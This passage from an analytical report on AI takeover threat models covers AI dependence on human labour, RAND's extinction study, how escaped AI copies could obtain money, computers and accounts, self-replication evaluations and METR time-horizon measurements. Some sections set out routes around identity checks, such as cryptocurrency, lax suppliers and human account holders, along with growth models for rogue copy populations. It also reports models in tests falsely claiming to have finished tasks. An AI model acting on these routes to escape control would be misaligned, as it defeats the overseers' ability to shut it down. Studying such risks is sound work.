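With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.65 and δ = 0.08, g is about 0.69 a year, so output doubles in one year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Robots would remove the second obstacle, since factories could make them too.

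Binder does the full calculation using the 402 industries in the US tables and 2017 production methods. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If people took half the output for their own use, it would double every 20 months. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference.

These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's factories, because machine tools and construction capacity are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière's central figures, though not by a wide margin. Binder also expects the boom to draw more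 people into factories at first.

Past emergencies suggest that such growth is possible but slow to begin. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The country's synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. Denain and Rivière caution that these cases are unusual because wartime governments could redirect whole industries, although demand for capable robots could be even larger.

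Binder discusses several objections. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy that switched to solar and nuclear power could still double in about two years. Companies might be slow to adopt the technology, but he thinks this would only delay the growth. Regulation could stop it in one country, but others would have a strong incentive to carry on. If robots could do all but one task in 20, the workers they freed could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

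The last of these answers is reasonable for economic growth, if people can learn the missing task quickly. It is much less useful for an AI system trying to operate without people. An economy that is 95 per cent automated can be extremely productive and still stop within weeks if nobody does the remaining 5 per cent. Depending on what those remaining tasks are, human workers might even gain bargaining power as the rest of the economy comes to rely on them.

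Binder's annual doubling also depends on AI that does not yet exist. He says that current systems are not close to his definition of artificial general intelligence and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will depend on people indefinitely, but it gives no date for when that dependence would end.

These delays are a serious problem for a sudden takeover by one system. A single factory would take six to nine months and expansion would take years more, so the system could not replace human industry in a few weeks. The delays are less of a problem for a takeover by many copies over several years, particularly if people are already building the robots for their own reasons.

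### Waiting for automation

An AI system with the goal of getting rid of people could wait until it no longer needed them. A post by AI Impacts argues that a careful system would first have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain, and that people would notice. People may find it hard to tell whether an AI system is deceiving them, but a system that runs its own chip factory and electricity grid is much easier to spot. A commenter objects that the post overstates the difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve the problem from the system's point of view. The commenter agrees that the system would need people for some time, but thinks the important question is how long.

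Visible tests work as a warning only if people see them as one. A robot-run chip factory would alarm people if an AI system had built it in secret, but they would see it as progress if a manufacturer opened it to cut costs. Richards and colleagues treat each step towards automation as a checkpoint, but nobody has to stop there, and Binder's point about competition between countries is a reason to expect that many would not.

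Waiting is also risky for the system, because it would have to hide its aim for years while people inspected it, retrained it or replaced it with a newer model. And if it needs every part of the supply chain, a single country could delay it by refusing to automate an essential part.

### Hiring and persuading people

The system could also get people to do physical work for it. Anthropic tried a harmless version of this in 2025, when it let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people from the company Andon Labs restocked the shelves when it asked. Claude was not a good shopkeeper. The helpers also knew they were working for an AI system, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether one could recruit people secretly. But the physical work was easy because restocking a fridge takes no special skill.

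An AI system can rely on skilled people for physical work, such as fitting a replacement part, without any advance in robotics. These people do not have to support the system's aims, because they may do the work as part of an ordinary job. An electrician who repairs a data centre's power supply, for example, does not usually ask what every program in the building is doing.

AI Impacts replies that a system relying on persuasion or force would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. This is a strong objection to a plan that needs thousands of people to openly revolt against their governments, but a weaker one if the system only needs them to keep doing their jobs. Workers in mines, chip factories and power stations already support AI systems without having to agree to anything beyond an employment contract.

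Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose to counter this by working on present problems, such as AI-assisted fraud, and by training people to recognise manipulation, as companies now train staff to recognise phishing. This would help against deceptive requests but would do little about honest ones, because a request to do a legal task for fair pay may contain no manipulation to recognise.

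Human helpers are a risk to the system because they can refuse, make mistakes or tell someone. A large operation needs more of them, so secrecy is harder for thousands of copies acting over months than for one copy doing a single task.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes between an AI system that rules a world without humans and one that gains power over people while keeping them alive and working. Only the first would need independent robots. A system that cannot replace people remains vulnerable, because it needs a constant supply of electricity, which they could cut off.

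Many rulers have depended on the people they ruled, and such rule can last for a long time. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials in the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people for Britain. These officials relied entirely on Indian farmers, clerks and soldiers. That gave them a strong reason not to kill all Indians, but it did not give Indians control of their government. The comparison with an AI system is imperfect, because the officials had a powerful state behind them and an AI system might not.

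People depend on plants for oxygen and food, yet they have cleared forests and bred crops to suit themselves. If AI systems depended on people in the same way, humanity might survive but have no say over its future, which would be an existential catastrophe under this report's definition.

Dependence gives people some leverage. Binder notes that needing taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep governments accountable, and that rulers who can live on oil revenue find it easier to ignore their citizens. Power-station workers could similarly threaten to stop work if an AI system abused its position. To use that threat, they would have to agree among themselves, accept blackouts in their own homes and hospitals, and act before robots could replace them.

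Dependence on humans therefore does more to deter an AI system from causing early human extinction than to prevent humans from losing power to it. It deters only a system that understands its situation and wants to continue existing. AI Impacts says that its argument assumes long-term goals, and that a system without them might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers kill themselves as well as their victims. It adds that such a system would also have less reason to seek power. A system could also cause extinction by mistake. Richards and colleagues give an example from the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction.

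Dependence on human labour would hardly restrain an AI system that gained control gradually, because people would keep doing the physical work. If an electricity company let an AI system run its affairs, crews would still repair the lines. The system would depend on them completely, but if no manager had questioned its instructions for years, their work would keep it in charge.

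## How hard human extinction would be to bring about

An AI system that no longer needed people would still have to kill all of them to cause human extinction. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could do this. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They suspected that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe them out.

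Vermeer, the lead author, explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether an AI system could succeed if it tried to cause human extinction, and did not consider whether it would try. They counted only the death of the whole species, which excluded disasters that killed most people or destroyed organised society.

### Why RAND looked for scenarios

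Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer's team doubted that such figures help policymakers, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. With a scenario, by contrast, readers can check each step, and governments can see which obstacles are worth strengthening.

Limiting the question to whether AI could cause human extinction also avoids the dispute about whether AI systems would seek power. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory criticises most of the study but agrees with this choice. It argues that once AI is capable enough to take control, the danger exists whether the system's own aims or a malicious person triggers it.

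One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because there might always be another. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario can be plausible enough to worry about without being conclusive.

### The three routes

The team examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if a system launched every warhead in the world, Vermeer expects some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

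This finding depends on the weapons that exist today. Geist, another RAND researcher, made the same judgement about current arsenals at a panel covered by The Debrief, but added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to. The limit therefore results partly from what governments have chosen to build.

Engineered pandemics were harder to dismiss. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that an attacker would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

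Ordinary climate change would probably not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to regions that remained habitable. By contrast, the report describes a deliberate attempt to make the whole planet uninhabitable as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it finds AI's part in such an attempt unclear. People might be able to do it without AI, and it would require a very large industrial effort that escaped international monitoring.

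The study therefore supports the hypothesis less than the article's reassuring tone suggests. The team ruled out one route to extinction with some confidence and left two open. It also accepted that an attacker might combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everybody.

### The arithmetic of survivors

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If a disaster killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 820,000 would survive. A death rate of 99.999 per cent would leave 82,000, and 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,200. Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even a death rate of 99.9999 per cent could fall short of extinction.

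The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, counted any event that reduced the human population below 5,000 as extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the contest's forecasts to estimate the probability that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would cause extinction. The estimate is 0.2 per cent using forecasts from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and 3.9 per cent using those from specialists in the field.

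Those estimates differ by a factor of about 20, so neither is a firm guide. They also cover all engineered pandemics, including any that start by accident. A pandemic started by an attacker who wanted to kill everyone, and who kept trying after the first wave, would be more dangerous than the average one.

Where the survivors live matters as much as how many there are. If a disaster spared 0.01 per cent of people in every place, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor and a city of a million would have 100. Many of them would struggle to find one another or grow food. An island of 5,000 people that the disaster missed might have better prospects, because its families, farms and boats would still be there.

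Dispersal makes human extinction harder to bring about because a disaster has to reach every group. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities and each has only a 1 per cent chance of escaping. If their chances are independent, the probability that none escapes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a disaster that isn't directed at particular groups is likely to miss somebody.

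The calculation fails if an attacker searches for survivors, because remote communities' chances of survival are then no longer independent. An attacker that can find one community can probably find the next by the same means. For this reason the RAND team concluded that extinction by pandemic would require further action after society had begun to collapse.

Survival would not guarantee recovery. The RAND report acknowledges that a much smaller population without a functioning society would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a population can lose the ability to reproduce while its members are still alive. A few thousand people might restore the species if they were the right ages and had food and shelter, but not if they were elderly or starving.

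### Four things an attacker would need

Vermeer's team identified four capabilities and concluded that an AI system would need all of them to cause human extinction. Each capability is subject to different kinds of limits.

| Capability | Main limits | How the limits could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Technical: training, and refusal of harmful requests | Training goes wrong, or a person supplies the objective |
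| Control of key physical systems | Organisational: permissions and inspections. Technical: access controls. Physical: equipment that takes time to build | Operators connect the systems to AI, or someone with access helps |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Technical: mistakes over long tasks. Organisational: monitoring and reporting | The system becomes more reliable, or nobody investigates the warnings |
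| The ability to continue without human support | Physical: electricity, repairs and robots | People automate the necessary industries for their own reasons |

Since an attacker needs all four, a reliable limit on any one of them would be enough to stop it. But the four are not independent. A system that is good at persuasion could talk an engineer into giving it control of a machine, and a system that is good at hiding could wait until robots were common. Better planning would help with both.

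The need for an extinction objective is the most debatable of the four. The RAND report says that extinction by any of its three routes would not be plausible unless someone was "intentionally seeking that outcome". *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument in which extinction is a side effect. In this argument, people cannot specify everything they value, and a system pursuing an incomplete goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. Doing this on a large enough scale would destroy the conditions people need to live.

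Kovarik and colleagues do not claim that the argument is correct. The argument assumes a system with unlimited power to pursue its goal, whereas a real system would first need an enormous industry. Extinction as a side effect is therefore unlikely in a sudden takeover, but it remains possible if AI systems already run most industry. RAND's claim about intent covers only its three routes, so it does not rule out extinction as a side effect.

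A person could also give an AI system the objective of causing human extinction, and the system could use whatever capabilities it had to pursue it. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

To cause human extinction, an AI system would need to be able to keep operating without people, even if it did not care about its own survival. Killing most of humanity would cut off the human labour that current AI depends on, so the attack would stop while some people were still alive. Human helpers could not solve this problem, because they would either be dead or be survivors themselves.

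Robots might eventually solve this problem. In a separate 2025 paper, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system, though existing safety practices for computer-controlled machinery could reduce the danger if operators applied them properly. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks the extinction study relies too heavily on robots in its pandemic scenario, since a system could hire or persuade people instead. This criticism is fair for the early stages of an attack, but it does not explain who would carry out the final stages.

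### Routes that nobody has found

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND's method is that an advanced AI system would have no reason to limit itself to three routes that people already know about. The RAND team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than itself. If the team could not see how such a system would cause human extinction, that would not show it was impossible, just as a weak chess player can lose to a grandmaster without seeing beforehand how it will happen.

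A failed search for routes to human extinction is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an undiscovered route exists. If researchers had a 90 per cent chance of finding such a route if it existed, and found nothing, the reader should lower that probability to about 9 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, the reader should lower it to about 44 per cent. A study of three known threats is closer to the second case, because it was not designed to discover new ones.

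Kovarik and colleagues explain why a better search would be difficult. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI system would cause extinction, so researchers have to use models. In an informative model, almost any part of the environment would have to be open to change. The system would also need at least one way around its restrictions, such as acting through others, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers had not foreseen. But to prove anything rigorously, experts would have to work out the system's best strategy, which is usually possible only in simple models, and those are likely to leave out some of the features that matter.

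Current science might be unable to detect the dynamics behind extinction risk, whether or not the risk is real. This weakens any confident claim that humanity is safe because no route to extinction is known, or in danger because an unknown one might exist.

One commenter on the Observatory's post defends RAND by pointing out that even a very intelligent system would have a limited set of tools, and asks the critics for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND missed. The post contains none. The critics could reply that they would expect to be unable to think of one, but that reply would work equally well against any evidence of safety.

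RAND's better defence is that some of the obstacles it identifies apply to any method of causing extinction. An unknown weapon would still have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations, and something would have to deal with any survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that an AI system could cause a terrible disaster, or outperforms people on a difficult intellectual task, supports only part of that explanation.

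### Losing power with most people alive

None of these obstacles would necessarily prevent a permanent loss of human power. The Existential Risk Observatory illustrates this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. The Netherlands then surrendered. In RAND's example, by contrast, the deaths of 99.99 per cent of humanity would not be enough to cause extinction.

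The comparison with the Dutch surrender in 1940 exaggerates how easy a takeover would be. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was winning, so the bombing of Rotterdam was not the only reason for the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, because Allied armies defeated Germany. Humanity's loss of power would be permanent only if no outside force could reverse it and no revolt from within succeeded. Still, people usually give in long before an opponent has killed them all.

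Extinction would also be easier to bring about for a system that had already taken control, because it would no longer need to hide and could order people to build what it lacked. In the comments on the post, a defender of the Observatory's position argues that such a system could take as long as it liked. It would still need RAND's four capabilities, but it could acquire them after taking control. It might have no reason to cause extinction, however, because people who had lost all power might be useful to it or not in its way.

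There are so many people, spread so widely, that a single AI system would find it very hard to kill everyone within weeks in a sudden takeover. This would be less of an obstacle to many copies of a system that first gained control and then waited for automation. It would do almost nothing to prevent a gradual loss of control, which need not kill anyone.

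## Money, computers and identity checks outside the developer

Many copies of an AI system could wait years for automation only if something paid to keep them running. A system normally runs on its developer's computers at the developer's expense, and the developer can switch it off. To run independently, it needs a copy of its weights or paid access to a model, suitable computers, an income, and accounts that pass banks' and suppliers' checks.

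### What independence requires

Paid access to a model is the easier way to start. The software that keeps an agent's notes and operates its tools can run on a small rented server and send each request to a model that a developer hosts. This is cheap, but the developer can read the requests and close the account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines how an agent might support itself, points out that it would depend on services that accept its payments for running the model and for computing and storage.

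A system that has its own weights does not need a developer's service, but it needs enough hardware to run them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take 63 GPUs, or eight servers with eight GPUs each. A model with 26 billion parameters would fit on one H100. Nolan adds that the largest models have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for developers to monitor them and shut them down.

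The computers an AI system runs on cost money every hour, whether or not it has found work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* says that the agent's expected income must cover its running costs, and that it would need reserves for bad luck. It would also need somewhere to keep the money, but an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot open a bank account in its own name.

### What the tests of self-replication found

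In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *RepliBench*, a set of tests covering four abilities: obtaining model weights, installing a copy on another computer, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copy running without people regaining control. AISI worked backwards from a successful escape to identify the abilities it would require, then wrote 20 families of tasks to test them in simulated settings.

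Seven leading models of the time took the tests. When one success in ten attempts was enough, the best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds only 6.7 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Such a low success rate may be enough for finding a cheap server, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it is not enough for a step where the first failure alerts someone.

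Every model failed completely on a simulated identity check. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system without human helpers, though it expected later models to do much better on the identity check. The models were already good at using the websites of companies that rent out computers, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

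AISI designed the tests to identify models that cannot replicate on their own. A model that cannot do all the component tasks probably lacks this ability, but a model that can do each of them separately might still fail to do them in order. The scores could also be too low, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

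AISI's later Frontier AI Trends Report compares models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. If a system had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

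AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a real system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts.

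In 2026, Palisade Research and Anthropic each showed in controlled tests that models could copy themselves between computers (Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*; The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Security specialists objected that the test networks were far easier than real ones. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, also pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had explicitly told the models to spread.

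These objections are fair, but they apply to the difficulty of the tests, not the direction of progress. According to Nolan, Anthropic found that small models could handle many of the steps but not the whole process. Nolan also reports that Anthropic expects this gap to close by the end of 2026. That forecast extends a past trend and could easily be wrong by some months.

Size is a more lasting obstacle for the largest models. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. A 5-terabyte model would take about 11 hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which would give a network manager looking for unusual traffic plenty of time to find it.

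### How identity checks work as a limit

A bank that opens an account verifies the customer's name, address and identity documents. If the customer is a company, the bank tries to find out who owns or controls it. The bank then watches for payments that do not fit the customer's stated business, and it can freeze the account while it investigates. An AI agent that passed the first check could still lose access to its money months later.

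Running many copies of an agent is less likely to defeat an identity check than an obstacle that depends on chance. If an agent fails a task because it makes random mistakes, some of a thousand copies will succeed. But copies share the same weights, so if one lacks the ability to pass a check, the others probably lack it too. Complete failure at one necessary step is therefore more reassuring than a low average score across all the steps. However, once a model learns to pass a bank's check, every copy gains that ability at once.

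Identity checks can make it harder for an AI agent to operate independently, but not impossible, because some suppliers check their customers less carefully than banks do. RepliBench's simulated sign-up for a cloud-computing account, for example, involved email and text-message verification. Some sellers also accept cryptocurrency, which the models in AISI's tests handled well. An agent restricted to such sellers would have fewer choices and might pay more, and it would lose its computers if those sellers tightened their rules.

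Identity checks also leave a record. If investigators link one account to an escaped system, the bank's files may lead them to the system's other accounts. This helps only if the bank keeps the files and somebody asks for them.

### How a population of copies could grow

In 2024 METR analysed what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, obtain computers and make more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to the growth of such a population, though it did not test this by experiment. Several weak obstacles can still keep a population small if each reduces its income or shortens the life of its copies.

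A simple model shows how sensitive growth is to income. Suppose that a copy costs c dollars an hour to run and K dollars to start, and that it earns r dollars an hour. If the copies pool their surplus and spend all of it on new copies, the population grows at the rate

g = (r − c)/K − μ,

where μ is the fraction of copies that shut down in each unit of time because of closed accounts, faults or discovery. The population doubles every (ln 2)/g.

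In an invented example, a copy of an AI system costs $20 an hour to run and $14,400 to start, which equals 30 days of running costs. A copy that earns $25 an hour has $5 left over, so it needs 2,880 hours, or 120 days, to pay for another. If no copies are lost, the population doubles sooner, in about 83 days (120 × ln 2), because new copies soon add their own surplus.

| Earnings per hour | Surplus per hour | Time for one copy to fund another | Doubling time with pooled money | Time from 1,000 copies to a million |
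|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | −$1 | Never | None: the population dies out | Never |
| $25 | $5 | 120 days | 83 days | About 2.3 years |
| $40 | $20 | 30 days | 21 days | About 7 months |

A copy that earns $19 an hour would last 30 days with $720 in savings. A population of such copies would disappear, but if each copy earned $6 an hour more, the population would grow a thousandfold in a little over two years.

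Losses have a similarly large effect. If suppliers closed 1 per cent of copies each day, the population earning $25 an hour would shrink, because each copy takes 120 days to replace itself but would last only 100 on average. The population earning $40 would still double about every 30 days. Banks and computer suppliers can therefore stop growth without finding every copy, provided they close copies faster than the remaining ones can pay for replacements.

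Pooling money also has a drawback, because payments between copies connect their accounts. One arrangement in *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives each copy its own wallet and lets it keep all its revenue. Freezing one account would then stop only that copy. But each copy would have to save the full cost of starting a new one alone, so at $25 an hour the population would double every 120 days instead of every 83.

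*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a minimum population for takeoff, so smaller groups might not grow at all. In the example above, suppose a copy earns $19 an hour working alone but $25 in a group of at least 100, because the group can divide up the work. A single escaped copy would run out of money, while 100 copies that escaped together would multiply. Anything that kept groups small would then protect people more than you would expect from average earnings.

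### What copies could earn

The shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office lost money in its first month in 2025. A later version with newer models and improved tools did better. In both cases people supplied the premises, the accounts and the customers, so neither result shows what an agent could earn without that help. A useful measurement would subtract the cost of running the model and of any human help, and last long enough to include refunds, unpaid bills and closed accounts.

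*Self-Sovereign Agent* lists trading shares and cryptocurrencies as one possible source of income for an agent, citing research on agents that do this. Trading would avoid the need to find customers. But an agent can profit from a trade only when someone else has set the wrong price, and professional traders can use the same models to look for those mistakes.

An escaped copy would also face competition in lawful work. If a company can run a model for $20 an hour and sell its work for $21, customers have no reason to pay an escaped copy $25 for the same work. The escaped copy probably has higher costs, because it must avoid suppliers with strict checks and replace the accounts it loses. Competition could therefore push its earnings close to the level at which the population of escaped copies stops growing.

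This argument is weaker if the escaped model is better than anything on the market. Someone who stole an unreleased model might have an advantage for months, until competitors caught up. A system that makes money through fraud or theft also doesn't face ordinary price competition, though victims and the police then have a reason to look for it.

Income would also have to grow enormously to support a large population of copies. A thousand copies at $20 an hour cost about $175 million a year, which a medium-sized company might earn. A million copies cost about $175 billion a year. Someone would notice a new economic actor of that size, even if they did not at first realise it was an AI system.

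In a later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR repeated an earlier conclusion that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create a risk of rogue replication. The new model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, and METR found no important change in how OpenAI had built or trained it. Running a business for months requires reliable work over much longer periods.

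OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, which is a reason for some caution. The judgement also concerned small improvements on models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026. Agents may in any case find it easier to start a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where the weights and computers are already in place. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents could plausibly have started a minimal one.

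### Whether prices would stop a runaway producer

Mueller makes an economic argument against unlimited growth. A system that keeps producing more of something has to buy more inputs, which raises their price, while each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before. At some point another unit costs more than it is worth, and the system stops producing more.

For example, suppose a paperclip maker's first paperclip costs one cent to make, the second two cents, and so on, because metal becomes scarcer. If customers pay five cents per paperclip, a maker who wants profit stops after the fifth, since the sixth would lose a cent.

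The argument is correct for a business that pays its bills and wants profit. It also applies to escaped copies that support themselves through lawful work, because they would compete with one another for customers. Suppose each copy costs $20 an hour to run. The first copy earns $40 an hour, but earnings per copy fall by $5 each time the population doubles. After four doublings there are 16 copies, each earning only what it costs to run, and growth stops. If earnings fall by only $1 at each doubling, growth continues for 20 doublings, to about a million copies. In this model, falling returns always limit the population, but the limit may be too high to be safe.

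Rising prices do not constrain a system that uses other people's computers without permission. Anthropic estimates, according to Nolan, that self-copying software built on small models could double the number of devices it occupied every few days. That is several times faster than the 21 days in the paying example, mainly because the software would not have to save up for each new machine. However, nobody has observed this outside a test, and such devices would run a model slowly.

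The market price of computers would do little to limit an AI system that stole them. But even if it stole every suitable computer, it would still have to wait for factories to make more, and owners would disconnect machines that stopped working properly.

Falling marginal value depends on what the producer wants. A system that valued only paperclips, and valued each one equally, would have no reason to stop at five. With $50.50, it would spend everything and make 100. Twice as much money would buy only 141, so rising costs would limit how many it could make, but they wouldn't give it a reason to stop trying.

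Additional resources can become more valuable to a system that seeks power as it acquires them. For example, the first 49 per cent of a company's voting shares may bring only influence, while the next 2 per cent brings control, so a buyer seeking control will pay more per share for the last few. Thorstad and Grace doubt that AI systems would pursue power so single-mindedly, and economic arguments alone are not enough to settle that dispute.

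Rising prices are most effective against a sudden takeover by one AI system that has to buy its resources. Chip factories cannot expand in a few weeks, so a single buyer that wanted a large share of the world's processors would have to outbid existing users, driving up the price very quickly. Many copies buying a little at a time over several years would raise prices less, and suppliers would have time to build more.

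### Published weights and willing helpers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a system based on such a model does not need to steal the weights. AISI explains that people can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it does not host, and it cannot withdraw the model because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it.

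A copy of a published model still needs a computer, and usually an income and an account. Publication may make it harder for the copy to earn money, since every lawful business can offer the same model's work. It also makes escaped copies harder to recognise, because if thousands of customers are running the same model for ordinary purposes, a data centre operator has no reason to suspect one more.

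An AI system does not have to pass a bank's identity check if a person supplies the account. The bank verifies a real customer with genuine documents, but its check does not establish who decides what to do with the money. AISI's finding that models failed the identity test therefore does not apply in this case.

The helper may want payment. If a copy earns $40 an hour and pays a helper $10 of that, its hourly surplus falls from $20 to $10 and its doubling time rises from 21 days to 42. A copy earning $25 an hour would lose $5 an hour if it paid the same. Some people might help for free, perhaps because they sympathise with the system or set it running themselves.

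One human helper can hold accounts for only a limited number of copies before the volume of payments looks odd. If each helper covered 20 copies, a population of 1,000 would need 50 helpers, any of whom might quit, steal the money or go to the police. The helpers would also be legally responsible for what happened in their accounts.

A company that puts an AI system in charge of its purchasing gives it what an escaped copy would struggle to obtain: a bank account held by a company that passed the bank's checks honestly, income from customers, and computers that the company pays for because they are useful. Money would limit the system only if the company ran short, and a profitable company might keep paying for years.

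## Errors, memory and concealment over long tasks

An AI system that has money and computers still has to carry out its plan, and a mistake at any step can stop a long plan. If a project has 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding, all of them succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the project almost always fails.

Real projects can tolerate more errors than this, because an agent can often notice a failed step and repeat it. But some failures can expose an unauthorised project even if the agent fixes them. A crashed server or an unexpected bill, for example, may lead an engineer to investigate. If one step in 100 fails and one failure in 20 alerts somebody, the chance of at least one alert over 1,000 steps is about 39 per cent.

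An agent working on an authorised task can ask its supervisor for help if it lacks a password or has misunderstood an instruction. An agent acting outside its intended scope cannot ask without drawing attention, so it has to deal with more of its mistakes alone.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence on how agents cope with longer tasks is METR's series of time-horizon measurements. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

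METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI agent then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

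METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could share them out. In a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complicated system.

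| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (reported) | About a working week |

The figures become less certain towards the bottom of the table. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not tell how much harder a task it could solve. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

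METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from a report by The Information.

### A month-long project under different models

An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours might be given a project that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Its chance of finishing depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer than 16 hours.

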